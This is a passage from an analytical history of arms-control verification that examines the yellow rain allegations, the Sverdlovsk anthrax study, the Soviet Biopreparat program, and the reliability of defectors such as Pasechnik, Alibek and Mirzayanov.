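Supporters of the charge replied that the critics had focused on the samples. A State Department official told The Harvard Crimson (*Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*) that there was "a substantial body of evidence collected from other means". Fort Freedom's *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting*, a rejoinder to the 1987 article, also called the leaf samples only part of a larger body of evidence. Officials said secret intelligence confirmed the dates refugees gave for attacks. The public could not check this claim, but the joint team's interviews make it less convincing. The Hmong reckoned time by seasons, and three family groups from one village could not agree on the date of an attack they had all reported.

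Defenders also argued that the pair of toxins in the yellow powder rarely occurred together in nature, but this argument is weaker because no second laboratory found both. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers reported a synthetic industrial chemical in his sample and argued that this ruled out a natural origin. But a Hmong soldier had scraped that sample from a plant and given it to an American in a refugee camp, who gave it to ABC News. ABC sent it to a private laboratory, which moved it into new vials and sent it to Rosen. The chemical was common in lubricants, detergents and treated paper, so it could have contaminated the sample at any point.

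Bee feces on the leaves do not prove that no attack took place. The Hmong were living through a war, and bees cannot explain every death or illness they described. But Washington had made a specific charge about toxins in a yellow rain. Seeley and three colleagues wrote in a letter to Scientific American (1986) that for the charge to hold, aircraft must have sprayed lethal amounts of a different material that nobody noticed. No one had recovered a chemical munition or medically confirmed a victim.

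After the Cold War, Alibek, Yeltsin and others confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a large biological weapons program, but no comparable confirmation has surfaced that Moscow supplied toxins for use in Laos or Cambodia. Gizmodo's *Was This Mysterious Yellow Rain a Chemical Weapon* mentions reports that the Soviet Union tested such toxins on prisoners. Even if those reports are right, they don't show that it supplied the toxins to an ally. The closed Russian military files could still contain evidence that it did, but for now the yellow rain charge is unsupported and probably wrong.

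### Why one investigation succeeded

The yellow rain tests met none of the three conditions that Seeley and his colleagues gave for calling a chemical finding unequivocal. A second laboratory must confirm the finding independently. Investigators must test suitable controls at the same time and disclose the results in full. The integrity of the samples must be certain, which requires a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has held them).

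The Sverdlovsk study came much closer, though it was mostly fieldwork. The tissue came from known autopsies, and two pathologists who had taken part in them helped to re-examine it. It also remained available to other scientists, who later recovered the bacterium's genome from autopsy specimens, as Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* reports. Few cases occurred outside the strip, and the wind rarely blew along it on other days that month, so the rest of the city and month served as controls. Nobody repeated the whole study, but before the American team published anything, the Sverdlovsk pathologists had concluded from their own work that the victims inhaled the spores.

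The two groups of interviewers also asked different kinds of questions. Those in the Thai camps asked people to describe the attacks, which a frightened or eager witness could easily get wrong. Guillemin's team asked families where a relative had worked and whether he had been on vacation. Most of the answers had no obvious bearing on who was to blame, so relatives had little reason to invent them, and one household had diary notes that supported its answers.

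Access to the site made much of this possible. American investigators studied yellow rain mostly from Thailand, across the border from the alleged attacks. Until 1992, the American case on Sverdlovsk also relied heavily on hearsay, because the Soviet government kept the city closed to foreign investigators. Meselson's team walked the streets where the Sverdlovsk victims had lived and interviewed people inside Compound 32. It conducted no interviews in Compound 19, and Western governments had still not managed to arrange visits to Russia's military biological facilities by May 1996, according to Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*. The team could still identify the source because the wind had carried the anthrax outside the fence.

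## The hidden biological weapons program that defectors described

The military institute behind the Sverdlovsk leak belonged to a program that employed tens of thousands of people, most of them in officially civilian organizations. Western intelligence services had suspected the military institutes for years, but they learned the purpose of the civilian ones only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

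### Expansion during the treaty talks

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work was going badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Igor Domaradskij, later a senior scientist in the program, claimed the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas suggests two reasons for the decline. Many in the Defense Ministry thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had the backing of Soviet leaders until 1964.

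The Soviet government revived its biological weapons program while diplomats were negotiating the BWC. It at first opposed Britain's proposal for a separate ban on biological weapons, then changed its position in 1971. At the end of that year the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The British draft of the treaty had banned research and provided for on-site verification. The American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, and their governments signed the treaty in April 1972.

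The decision itself remains secret, and historians date it slightly differently. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971. Either way, the Soviet Union decided to expand its program before signing the convention. The program became a violation when the convention took effect in March 1975. That year, a Soviet diplomat declared that his country had no biological weapons.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Communist Party, was the chief scientific advocate of the expansion. He argued that the new techniques of genetic engineering had military uses. Research on these uses became the main difference between the new program and the old one.

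### Biopreparat and its partners

In 1972 the government set up a secret council under the Academy of Sciences to supervise the work, and a year later it created Biopreparat. Outsiders saw it as a network of institutes and factories that made drugs, vaccines and other biological products. General V. I. Ogarkov headed it in its early years, and General Yuri Kalinin ran it later.

Leitenberg describes four main parts of the program: the Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health, and Biopreparat. The Ministry of Defense's Fifteenth Directorate coordinated the military institutes and paid for Biopreparat's weapons work. The ministry also ran the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Agriculture developed weapons against crops and livestock. About a dozen institutes under the Ministry of Health, including some that normally controlled plague outbreaks, looked for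 pathogens with military potential. Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences also contributed.

The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet arms production, gave Biopreparat projects in five-year plans and monitored them until they were ready for the military. The last plan contained nearly 300 projects, according to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Alibek and his colleagues called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer".

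Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus the test island. Other totals differ, partly because they include different things. The former British intelligence analyst Christopher Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, counted 52 sites under Biopreparat alone, including some workshops and garages.

Estimates of the number of employees also vary. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) put the total at about 65,000. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999), in Issues in Science and Technology, reported Alibek's figures, and Davis made his own estimate.

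| | Smithson | Alibek, as Tucker reports | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 30,000 on weapons work | 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers | At least 50,000 |
| Ministry of Defense | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 10,000 | 10,000 | No figure |
| Total | 65,000 | 70,000 | At least 65,000 |

These totals look more independent than they are. Smithson drew partly on Alibek's book and on Tucker, who was reporting what Alibek said. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban 1993), which reported Pasechnik's first interview, gives his lower figure of 25,000 Biopreparat employees in the 1980s. The figures may differ partly because some include everyone on the payroll and others only those whose work served the weapons program. About 65,000 is a reasonable estimate for the peak, but it could be wrong by many thousands.

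The cost was modest for a program of that size. Pasechnik said Biopreparat received 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Davis estimated that it cost at least 1.5 billion roubles over its first 15 years, which also averages to at least 100 million a year. But Davis had helped question Pasechnik, so his estimate may repeat what Pasechnik told him.

### Plants kept ready for war

The program relied on standby plants rather than a huge stored arsenal. According to Leitenberg, it had at least seven or eight, which together could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. Tucker lists plants at Omutninsk, Pokrov, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan and Stepnogorsk. The Stepnogorsk plant, in Kazakhstan, took over production from Sverdlovsk after the anthrax leak.

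A standby plant is hard for an arms control treaty to deal with because its equipment is dual-use, and in peacetime it may hold no weapons and make a lawful product. The BWC bans equipment "designed to use" biological agents for hostile purposes, meaning delivery equipment, but it does not limit the size of a factory or the number of its fermenters. An inspector who found such a plant idle would have to judge what its owners planned to do with it.

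### How the program stayed hidden

Biopreparat's best cover was the civilian work it really did. Many of its factories made veterinary products and medicines, including some for export. Davis estimated that civilian work never accounted for much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site, but that was enough to explain why the site existed and why it had microbiologists and fermenters.

In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the analyst explained that moving the work out of recognizable military sites made it much harder to detect. The civilian label also let managers refuse foreigners' requests to see a laboratory by claiming that its work was commercially secret. The network made much of its own equipment and biochemicals. This probably left fewer foreign purchases for Western officials to notice, although the Ministry of Trade covertly bought some equipment abroad.

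Secrecy inside the institutes was just as important. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former weapons scientists, describes four levels of access:

1. New scientists believed that they had joined an ordinary research project, such as a study of how a virus causes disease.
2. At the next level they learned that the work was secret, but their superiors told them it was a defense against an aggressive American program.
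3. A smaller group learned that the program was offensive and heard about some of its projects.
4. The most trusted received details of particular weapons and of how some of the projects fitted together.

The defensive explanation was useful because it could account for almost everything a scientist saw. Developing a vaccine also requires dangerous microbes, protective suits and animal tests. The explanation gave scientists a patriotic reason to keep quiet, too. Many still guessed the truth, because managers told them not to discuss their work with the laboratory next door and guards watched some buildings unusually closely. One scientist vomited within minutes of being officially told what the program was for.

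The program stayed secret for so long, despite having tens of thousands of employees, partly because most of them knew only a small part of it and those who knew more had no safe way to disclose it. Few people knew everything that happened even in their own institute. The KGB watched the staff and guarded the sites, many of which were in closed towns that did not appear on maps. Only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad, and because censors controlled the press, a scientist who objected could not go to a newspaper.

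The managers had cover identities too. Alibek was an army colonel but never wore his uniform at Biopreparat. He carried two versions of his internal passport, one identifying him as a civilian employee and the other showing his rank. The headquarters occupied a mansion on a small Moscow street, once owned by the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff. The staff talked for days after a car with American diplomatic plates stopped across the street and its passengers looked at the fence.

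Smithson notes that analysts could identify the bunkers at Stepnogorsk from above, but could not tell from the exteriors of the other buildings that they held production halls and laboratories. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, titled with his original name, Alibek said that Ministry of Defense facilities stored the finished weapons. Searching Biopreparat's factories for bombs would therefore have been the wrong way to check for a weapons program.

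### What Western services knew before October 1989

Western suspicions went back to the Second World War. German intelligence officers had questioned Soviet prisoners about biological weapons, and American forces captured two of these officers in 1945. Zilinskas reports that some of their information was wrong but much of it useful. German files also identified Vozrozhdeniye Island as a test site.

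American overhead photographs from 1957 showed military buildings, security measures and signs of testing on Vozrozhdeniye Island, but a 1965 intelligence report declined to classify it as a biological weapons test site. The apparent test grids were small and poorly defined compared with those at American proving grounds, the airstrip was simple, and people lived on another island only three miles away. In 1986 the DIA still called Vozrozhdeniye only a "candidate" site, although it had been the program's main open-air test site since the 1950s.

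In 1969 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had a research program and some ability to retaliate with biological weapons. The agency thought that the Soviet military doubted the weapons' usefulness and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Smithson calls this assessment "far off the mark", but the CIA's view of the military's doubts matches what Domaradskij said about the late 1960s. Part of the problem was that the Central Committee approved the expansion two years later, which made the assessment out of date.

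By then Western governments were putting less effort into looking for biological weapons. Davis recalls that after the United States gave up its own, governments cut budgets and closed intelligence desks, and many people who understood the technology changed jobs or retired. In 1979, even after the Sverdlovsk leak, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

American assessments in the 1980s were better informed than this neglect suggests. Analysts had identified at least seven military facilities and knew that the secret council under the Academy of Sciences had a supervisory role. They concluded from Soviet scientific literature that other ministries might be involved and that scientists were trying to genetically alter pathogens. They also had the émigrés' reports and satellite images from Sverdlovsk. In Britain, Davis and his colleagues knew "quite a lot of the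 bones", as he told Frontline, and by the mid-to-late 1980s they firmly believed that a substantial secret program existed.

American analysts lacked evidence that would convince a skeptic. Doug MacEachin, who headed arms control work at the CIA, later said that the American estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". The conclusion about genetic research was correct, but it rested largely on inference from published work, and analysts had no detailed account from inside the laboratories. They also did not know that Biopreparat existed mainly to serve the weapons program, or how large the program was. Seven suspect military sites would have been less than a fifth of the total even at 40 facilities, the lowest common estimate.

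### Pasechnik's account

In 1975, officials offered Pasechnik, a respected 38-year-old chemist, his own institute in Leningrad. He spent years struggling to get staff, equipment and buildings, and the institute began serious work only in 1980. It looked for ways to make biological agents more effective as weapons. Because it was in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains. Biopreparat handled the dangerous bacteria at its center in Obolensk, outside Moscow, and viruses at another in Koltsovo, in Siberia.

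Nobody told the institute's director outright what it was for. He said he worked it out from top-secret documents that reached him, and learned only after he left that the work broke an international treaty. He had reason to claim ignorance of the treaty, and we cannot check the claim, but his account fits the way the program restricted information even among senior staff.

He defected while on a business trip to the West. He later told Urban that he did so out of disgust with the work and to help stop the program. British intelligence questioned him for months and shared the results with the Americans early on. He could describe his institute's facilities, the work he knew of elsewhere and the orders from Biopreparat's council, including a 1984 order for intensive work on plague.

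Davis told Frontline that when he read the first message about the defector, his "heart sank". British analysts had been arguing over whether any Soviet biological weapons would be tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, able to change the outcome of a war. Pasechnik's information indicated that a large part of the program was strategic and that some agents were meant for use against cities.

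Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat showed analysts that a supposedly civilian drug company and a set of suspected military laboratories were parts of the same program. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in private, and the British press did not publish Pasechnik's name until January 1993. As a result, people following the public dispute over Sverdlovsk in 1990 and 1991 knew much less than the two governments did.

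### Alibek's wider view

Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until he left in 1992. A director such as Pasechnik knew his own institute well, but Alibek regularly attended meetings at the Kremlin, the Central Committee and army headquarters. Smithson names him as one of the few people with access to information on the whole program. In *Biohazard* he says that he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat. That fairly describes the breadth of what he told them, although Pasechnik had already explained what Biopreparat was.

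The US government had William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, question the defector in a series of secret meetings, according to NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*. Patrick could follow the technical parts of the defector's account and compare them with American experience.

Alibek provided much more information about production, the standby plants and how the military planned to use the weapons. The Soviet military had assigned some biological agents to attacks on cities and others to attacks on reinforcements and supply areas behind the front. He said he and the general in charge of the Fifteenth Directorate had updated these assignments as recently as 1989.

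He had also helped hide the program he later disclosed. He told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* (2003) that his task had been to invent and maintain a story that would keep American and British scientists from discovering the truth. He said he had strongly supported the program and accepted the order willingly. He also admitted that the facilities' offensive purpose was obvious to anyone who saw them.

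### Other witnesses and the plant at Stepnogorsk

Sources other than the two defectors support the basic story. Domaradskij published a memoir in 1995, four years before Alibek's book, and other Biopreparat scientists who stayed in Russia gave interviews or wrote their own accounts. Leitenberg and Zilinskas drew on these accounts for their long 2012 history of the program. Smithson visited 16 former Soviet biological weapons facilities, and American scientists gained access to once-secret laboratories through joint research projects.

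Some of the support for the defectors' accounts came from the Russian government. In 1992 its foreign ministry gave the United Nations a declaration confirming offensive research in several places, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. That September Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov said that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and had run an offensive research and development program from 1946 until March 1992. Because this admission was against Russia's interest, it is strong evidence that the program existed. But the declaration also claimed that the program had never achieved anything of military importance, and later Russian officials denied that it had been offensive at all.

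Managers outside Moscow did not always follow the new line. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute in December 1992, its new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Sventitsky maintained this even after Urban pointed out that officials in Moscow had already confirmed the institute's role. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

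The plant at Stepnogorsk provided physical evidence. It was in Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991, so the Russian military could no longer keep foreigners out. Americans visited it under Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US program that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. According to Smithson, one building held ten fermenters, each about four stories high and able to hold 20,000 liters. The plant was designed to make up to 300 metric tons of anthrax agent in ten months.

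The visits supported Alibek's account of large-scale production in a way that another interview could not. But the size of a fermenter does not show how often it was used. The equipment at Stepnogorsk is therefore good evidence of what the Soviet Union could have produced in a war and much weaker evidence of how much it had in storage.

### Tons, missiles and modified strains

The most serious disagreements are over quantities and weapons. Alibek wrote that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he had exaggerated how much the program could make, or did make, in a year. Published capacity figures are also hard to reconcile. Tucker reported that in 1987 the Biopreparat complex could produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week. The figure for Stepnogorsk works out to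 about seven tons a week, roughly 35 times as much from one plant. The two figures may describe different products or stages of production, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on any single number.

Leitenberg's broader claim of thousands of tons a year is at least consistent with the Stepnogorsk figure, because eight plants the size of Stepnogorsk could produce 2,400 tons in ten months. This is an estimate of wartime capacity, but some popular accounts have treated such estimates as descriptions of an existing stockpile.

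The claim about intercontinental missiles is more doubtful. Alibek said that at a meeting in 1988, officers told him of a decision to arm SS-18 missiles with biological agents and asked how long it would take to prepare them. Davis wrote that multiple-warhead missiles carrying plague were available before 1985. But Alibek said nobody had considered the SS-18 for this purpose before that meeting, so his account does not support Davis's earlier date for that missile. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

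Alibek's story could still be partly true, since the meeting he described was about planning to arm missiles, which could have happened even if no warhead was ever built or deployed. Leitenberg did find that the Soviet military had spray tanks for medium bombers and small bomblets that aircraft could drop. Those aircraft could reach Europe and China but not the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The available evidence supports this description of the arsenal better than one that includes missiles aimed at New York.

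It is also unclear how far the genetic research had changed the weapons. Leitenberg says that the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them by 1990, but that its stocks still consisted of older, unmodified strains. Smithson, by contrast, reports regular production of an antibiotic-resistant form of plague. Pasechnik told Urban that the effort to develop such a strain had not succeeded by the time he left, but he may not have known about work elsewhere, particularly in military laboratories. The research was extensive, but claims that its products had entered the arsenal need better evidence.

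The military laboratories are the largest gap in the record. A report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the Ministry of Defense's part of the program "larger and more important" than Biopreparat, although its staff was smaller by the usual estimates. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Biopreparat scientists who heard about it from military colleagues at work or in casual conversation. Alibek wrote that he could learn more from officers during a cigarette break than from a month of memos. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote his account.

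## How far insiders can be relied on to expose violations

Western governments learned what Biopreparat was for because Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist visiting France in 1989, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, recounts that British intelligence confirmed his identity and flew him to England within hours. The embassy had not expected him, and no inspection had prompted him to defect. How far verification can rely on insiders elsewhere depends on how often they come forward, how accurate they are, and what it takes for anyone to believe them.

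### How often insiders come forward

The Soviet biological weapons program allows a rough estimate of how often senior insiders defect. The BWC took effect in March 1975, and Pasechnik defected 14.6 years later, in October 1989. If the program employed 65,000 people throughout, they worked about 950,000 person-years (65,000 × 14.6). With one senior defector in that time, the rate was roughly one per million person-years.

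A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. If defections happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. An expected number of 0.025 over the whole period would then give only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing even one defection, and an expected number of 5.6 would give only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one or none. Dividing both numbers by 0.95 million person-years gives a 95 percent range of about 0.03 to 6 defectors per million person-years. A program of 65,000 people would lose a senior insider about every two and a half years at the top of that range and about every 500 years at the bottom.

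The range is wide, but it rules out a rate as low as one per 10,000 person-years, which would have produced about 95 senior defectors by 1989. In a program with 650 employees, even the highest rate in the range would mean an average wait of more than 250 years for one senior defector.

The inputs have problems too. The figure of 65,000 is an estimate of employment at the program's peak. If the average was half that, the rate doubles to about two per million. Most employees also knew too little to expose anything. If only the 9,000 scientists and engineers whom Alibek counted at Biopreparat could have given a useful account, the rate among them was about eight per million. Finally, the count ends on the day of the defection. If we therefore treat the 14.6 years as a waiting time, the top of the original range falls from 6 to about 4.

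The count of one may also be too low. Britain kept Pasechnik's name out of the press for more than three years, and Western services may have had other sources they never disclosed. Partial reports did get out, such as the émigrés' accounts of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they described an accident and did not expose Biopreparat.

The most misleading assumption is probably that every employee had the same chance to defect. Smithson found that many of the scientists objected to their work but felt they could not quit without extreme consequences, and only a handful could travel abroad. If fifty people both understood the program and traveled abroad, they would have accumulated only about 730 person-years, and one defection among them would be a rate more than a thousand times the overall one. Fifty is only an illustrative number, but the comparison suggests that lack of opportunity kept the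 rate down at least as much as unwillingness did.

Events after 1989 support this. Leitenberg mentions further defections from the biological program by September 1992, when Soviet controls had collapsed. In the Russian chemical weapons program, three insiders went public within about a year and a half, starting in October 1991. We don't know how many people worked on chemical weapons, but even if there were 65,000, three disclosures in that time would be about 30 per million person-years, roughly thirty times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough, because these chemists went to newspapers at home instead of defecting, and the first encouraged the others. But such a jump is hard to explain without the new freedom of the press.

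### Sorting Alibek's claims

Alibek was the most informative and most disputed of the defectors from the Soviet biological weapons program. His claims are easier to judge when we sort them by how he got the information.

He knew production firsthand, having developed an anthrax weapon and run a large production plant. Visitors to Stepnogorsk later found equipment on the scale he had described. He was also right that the Soviet Union held stocks of finished agents. Politburo documents that Leitenberg cites contain proposals to destroy them.

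The CIA and the Pentagon doubted Alibek's production figures, and one of his own calculations gives their doubts some support. In his book with Handelman, he estimated how quickly one large fermenter could produce enough anthrax to fill one missile. He assumed an output two to four times the average per fermenter implied by the design figures for Stepnogorsk. This does not prove that he exaggerated, because he was describing a fermenter at full capacity, which no plant could keep up for ten months. But an annual total can easily be inflated if it is calculated from a peak rate like this one.

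Alibek had little direct knowledge of the missiles. He wrote that by the 1970s the Soviet Union had found a way to use single-warhead intercontinental missiles to deliver biological agents. This claim goes beyond his story of the 1988 meeting about arming SS-18s, and it conflicts with Leitenberg, who found no evidence of any such warhead. By Alibek's own account, he had never met anyone from the unit that armed missiles until that meeting, and Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deploy its products. He therefore had to rely on what others told him about weapons of the 1970s. The military's files are still closed, so Leitenberg's negative finding cannot settle the question, but for now the claim about existing warheads is unproven and probably wrong. Alibek's account of discussing the idea with officers in 1988 is more believable because he was at the meeting.

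Insiders were even further removed from political decisions. Smithson, whose sources include Alibek's book, reports that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for new agents and two new production facilities. Zilinskas reports that in 1987 Gorbachev approved a secret decree to scale the program back gradually. The two accounts give opposite impressions of where the program was heading, although a government can start some projects while cutting others. Alibek's account is a poor guide to such decisions because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership reached them.

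Defectors also have reasons to exaggerate. Alibek said he wrote his book to warn readers about defenses he considered "dangerously inadequate", and a larger Soviet threat made that warning more urgent. His publisher described him on the title page as the man who ran the program, although he was first deputy chief of one part of it.

Scientists who stayed in their jobs had the opposite incentive, to play the program down. According to Smithson's summary of testimony by Alibek and other former weapons scientists, the program combined smallpox with another virus and tested the result on monkeys. Lev Sandakhchiev, who directed the virus center at Koltsovo, conceded only that his staff had made such combinations with vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine. Given his incentive, his admission is useful confirmation of the line of research, but it does not show whether the work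 went as far as the defectors said.

### Honest mistakes and planted stories

Some insiders mislead unintentionally because they believe their superiors' cover story. Zilinskas adds that the Soviet story had some truth behind it. The country had a real program to defend against biological attack, known as Problem 5, and officials used it to explain away the offensive one. Local officials who asked what a Biopreparat institute was doing were told that its work was defensive and therefore secret. A scientist who believed this could have sworn to a foreign inspector that the work was defensive and passed a lie detector test, so an insider's sincere denial is much weaker evidence than a sincere confession.

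Insiders can also get simple facts wrong. During the Second World War, German officers who questioned Soviet prisoners identified a suspicious institute called Mikrob but placed it near Moscow, when it was in Saratov, about 750 kilometers away. Zilinskas found anecdotal evidence that the institute later contributed to the offensive program. An analyst who looked for it near Moscow and found nothing might reasonably have dismissed the whole report.

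Some insiders are frauds, and one of the clearest examples was an American operation. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. Leitenberg reports that after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, a double agent told the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. The White House learned of the operation in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of the year. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed program. Leitenberg doubts that the deception influenced the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. But any service that has planted a false insider knows that the other side may do the same, so it has good reason to check a walk-in's story carefully.

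### Vil Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

Unlike Pasechnik and Alibek, who told their stories from abroad, Vil Mirzayanov told his while living in Moscow. An analytical chemist, he had spent more than 25 years at a secret institute there that developed chemical weapons. Its work included the Novichok ("newcomer") nerve agents, several families of compounds from a program code-named Foliant. Some were meant for binary weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals combine to form the poison.

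Mirzayanov first described this work in October 1991, in the Moscow newspaper *Kuranty*. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the West did not react. His superiors did notice, and he was among the first to lose his job when the institute cut its staff early in 1992.

He tried again on September 20, 1992, in *Moscow News*, this time with Lev Fedorov, a chemist who had no access to secret work. According to Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government collection of translated press reports, they claimed that the institute had developed an agent more powerful than VX, the strongest American nerve agent, and that a plant had made an industrial batch of it. They also said that the military had tested a binary version on the Ustyurt plateau in Uzbekistan in the first quarter of 1992, because avoiding American satellites at its usual test site had become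 too much trouble. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, the head of Russia's chemical disarmament, had said that production ended in 1987.

The two men also took the story to the *Baltimore Sun*'s Moscow bureau, as its reporter recalled for NDTV (2018). On October 22 security officers took Mirzayanov's front door off its hinges and arrested him for disclosing state secrets, a crime punishable by two to eight years in prison. He spent 11 days in Lefortovo prison.

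The legal basis for prosecuting Mirzayanov was weak. The government's list of state secrets was itself secret, and editors at the magazine *Novoye Vremya* could not find an official who could tell them what was on it. Waller (2016), in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, which describes the case as of December 1993, says that Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree in March 1993 to make the disclosures a crime retroactively. A commentary in the Congressional Record (1994) pointed out that the Russian constitution barred prosecution under secret laws. Mirzayanov's closed trial began in January 1994, and the authorities jailed him again when he refused to take part. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 1994, after American protests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994).

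Mirzayanov's prosecution made him more credible. A false statement cannot disclose a secret, and the Moscow newspaper *Trud* concluded from the arrest that his article contained true facts. A prosecutor all but confirmed this when he told *Izvestiya* that what Mirzayanov had published was on the list of state secrets. But he would not say which facts he meant, and unofficial sources told the paper that the offense was naming the place where the work was done. The arrest therefore showed that something in the article was true, but it did not confirm the whole article or support Mirzayanov's other claims. In an interview two days earlier, for example, he had claimed that Soviet troops used something more dangerous than tear gas on demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989. He said he knew this for certain, but he was relying on colleagues who had analyzed samples.

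Other insiders gave better support. Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist, had inhaled a Novichok agent in 1987 when a test chamber leaked. The KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage, and he kept his pension on condition that he stay silent. He spoke out late in 1992 and died the following July. In early 1993 Vladimir Uglev, who had helped design the agents, described fifteen years of work on hundreds of compounds. He had worked at a different site, in Shikhany on the Volga, so he could confirm the program from his own experience.

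### Which duties the chemists' disclosures concerned

Even if all of Mirzayanov's claims were true, they would not show that Russia had broken a treaty. The tests he described took place in early 1992, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and keeping chemical weapons, opened for signature only in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Geneva Protocol did not apply because it covered only the use of such weapons in war.

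Two US-Soviet agreements were more relevant. In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed a pact to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, but it was still unratified in late 1992. Making an industrial batch of a new agent was plainly contrary to its purpose. The other agreement, a memorandum signed in Wyoming in 1989, committed each side to give the other data on its chemical weapons. Waller describes it as requiring lists of compounds under development. According to the American compliance report for 1994, which Ford quotes, each side had to list its chemical weapon types, including any new binary agent it "had produced". Under that wording, a government could admit to research on Novichok and still deny that it had produced anything it had to list.

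Russian officials took roughly that position, saying that Russia had never given up defensive research and was not stockpiling Novichok, so it had nothing to report. "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules," Kuntsevich told the *Baltimore Sun*'s reporter, whose recollection the NZ Herald also published. If there was an industrial batch, this defense fails under either description of the memorandum. Waller went further and claimed that by December 1993 Kuntsevich's office had given Washington none of the required information. This may be too strong, because the Russian foreign ministry told Fedorov in 1992 that it had confidentially given the Americans the locations of its storage sites.

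Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, which obliged it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and ratified it in November 1997. The slides in *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019) report that Russia left the Novichok compounds out of its declaration. The treaty was in force by then, and the omission is the strongest legal charge to come out of Mirzayanov's disclosures.

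### Why Washington could not confirm the story

The US government first mentioned the new agent in its January 1993 compliance report, where it noted the published allegations but said it lacked enough information to judge their accuracy. Ford does not explain what was missing, but the allegations seem to have been hard to check. The *Moscow News* article was less than four months old, its main source was under criminal investigation in Moscow, and Uglev had not yet spoken. The authors had published no chemical structures that a laboratory could compare with a sample. Binary weapons are also difficult to detect from outside, and Uglev said that these agents could be made from commercially available chemicals.

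The caution was reasonable in 1993, particularly after the yellow rain affair. But confirmation came slowly. American reports in 2003 and 2005 found Russia's declaration under the convention incomplete, and the report for 2010 said only that the United States could not tell whether it was complete. Mirzayanov published the structures in a book that the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* dates to 2009. In March 2018, more than 26 years after the *Kuranty* article, British investigators identified a Novichok agent as the poison used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. The convention's members later added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, the first time they had amended the list.

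Pasechnik was believed much more readily than Mirzayanov. British analysts could question him in safety for months, and they already suspected a hidden program that his account helped explain. Mirzayanov had more colleagues willing to support him in public, but no foreign government could question him at length or visit his institute.

### Protecting insiders and checking what they say

Russian insiders spoke out when they had at least weak protection. Uglev and Vladimir Petrenko both relied on their immunity as members of the local council. Petrenko was a former army officer who said that a chemical weapons test in 1982 had ruined his health. After he criticized the prosecutions, managers at the Shikhany laboratory called a staff vote on whether to ask the council to lift his immunity. His accusers claimed that all the scientists voted against him, while his supporters said that 800 of the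 1,100 voters sided with him. Because these accounts conflict, the vote is poor evidence of what his former colleagues thought.

The law still affects which insiders talk. In 2006 Zilinskas noted that Russians risked prison for revealing details of secret pre-1992 programs and usually would not discuss them with foreigners. Scientists in other former Soviet republics were much more willing to talk, although they knew less. The two groups had similar professional backgrounds, so legal risk is the most likely reason for the difference in openness.

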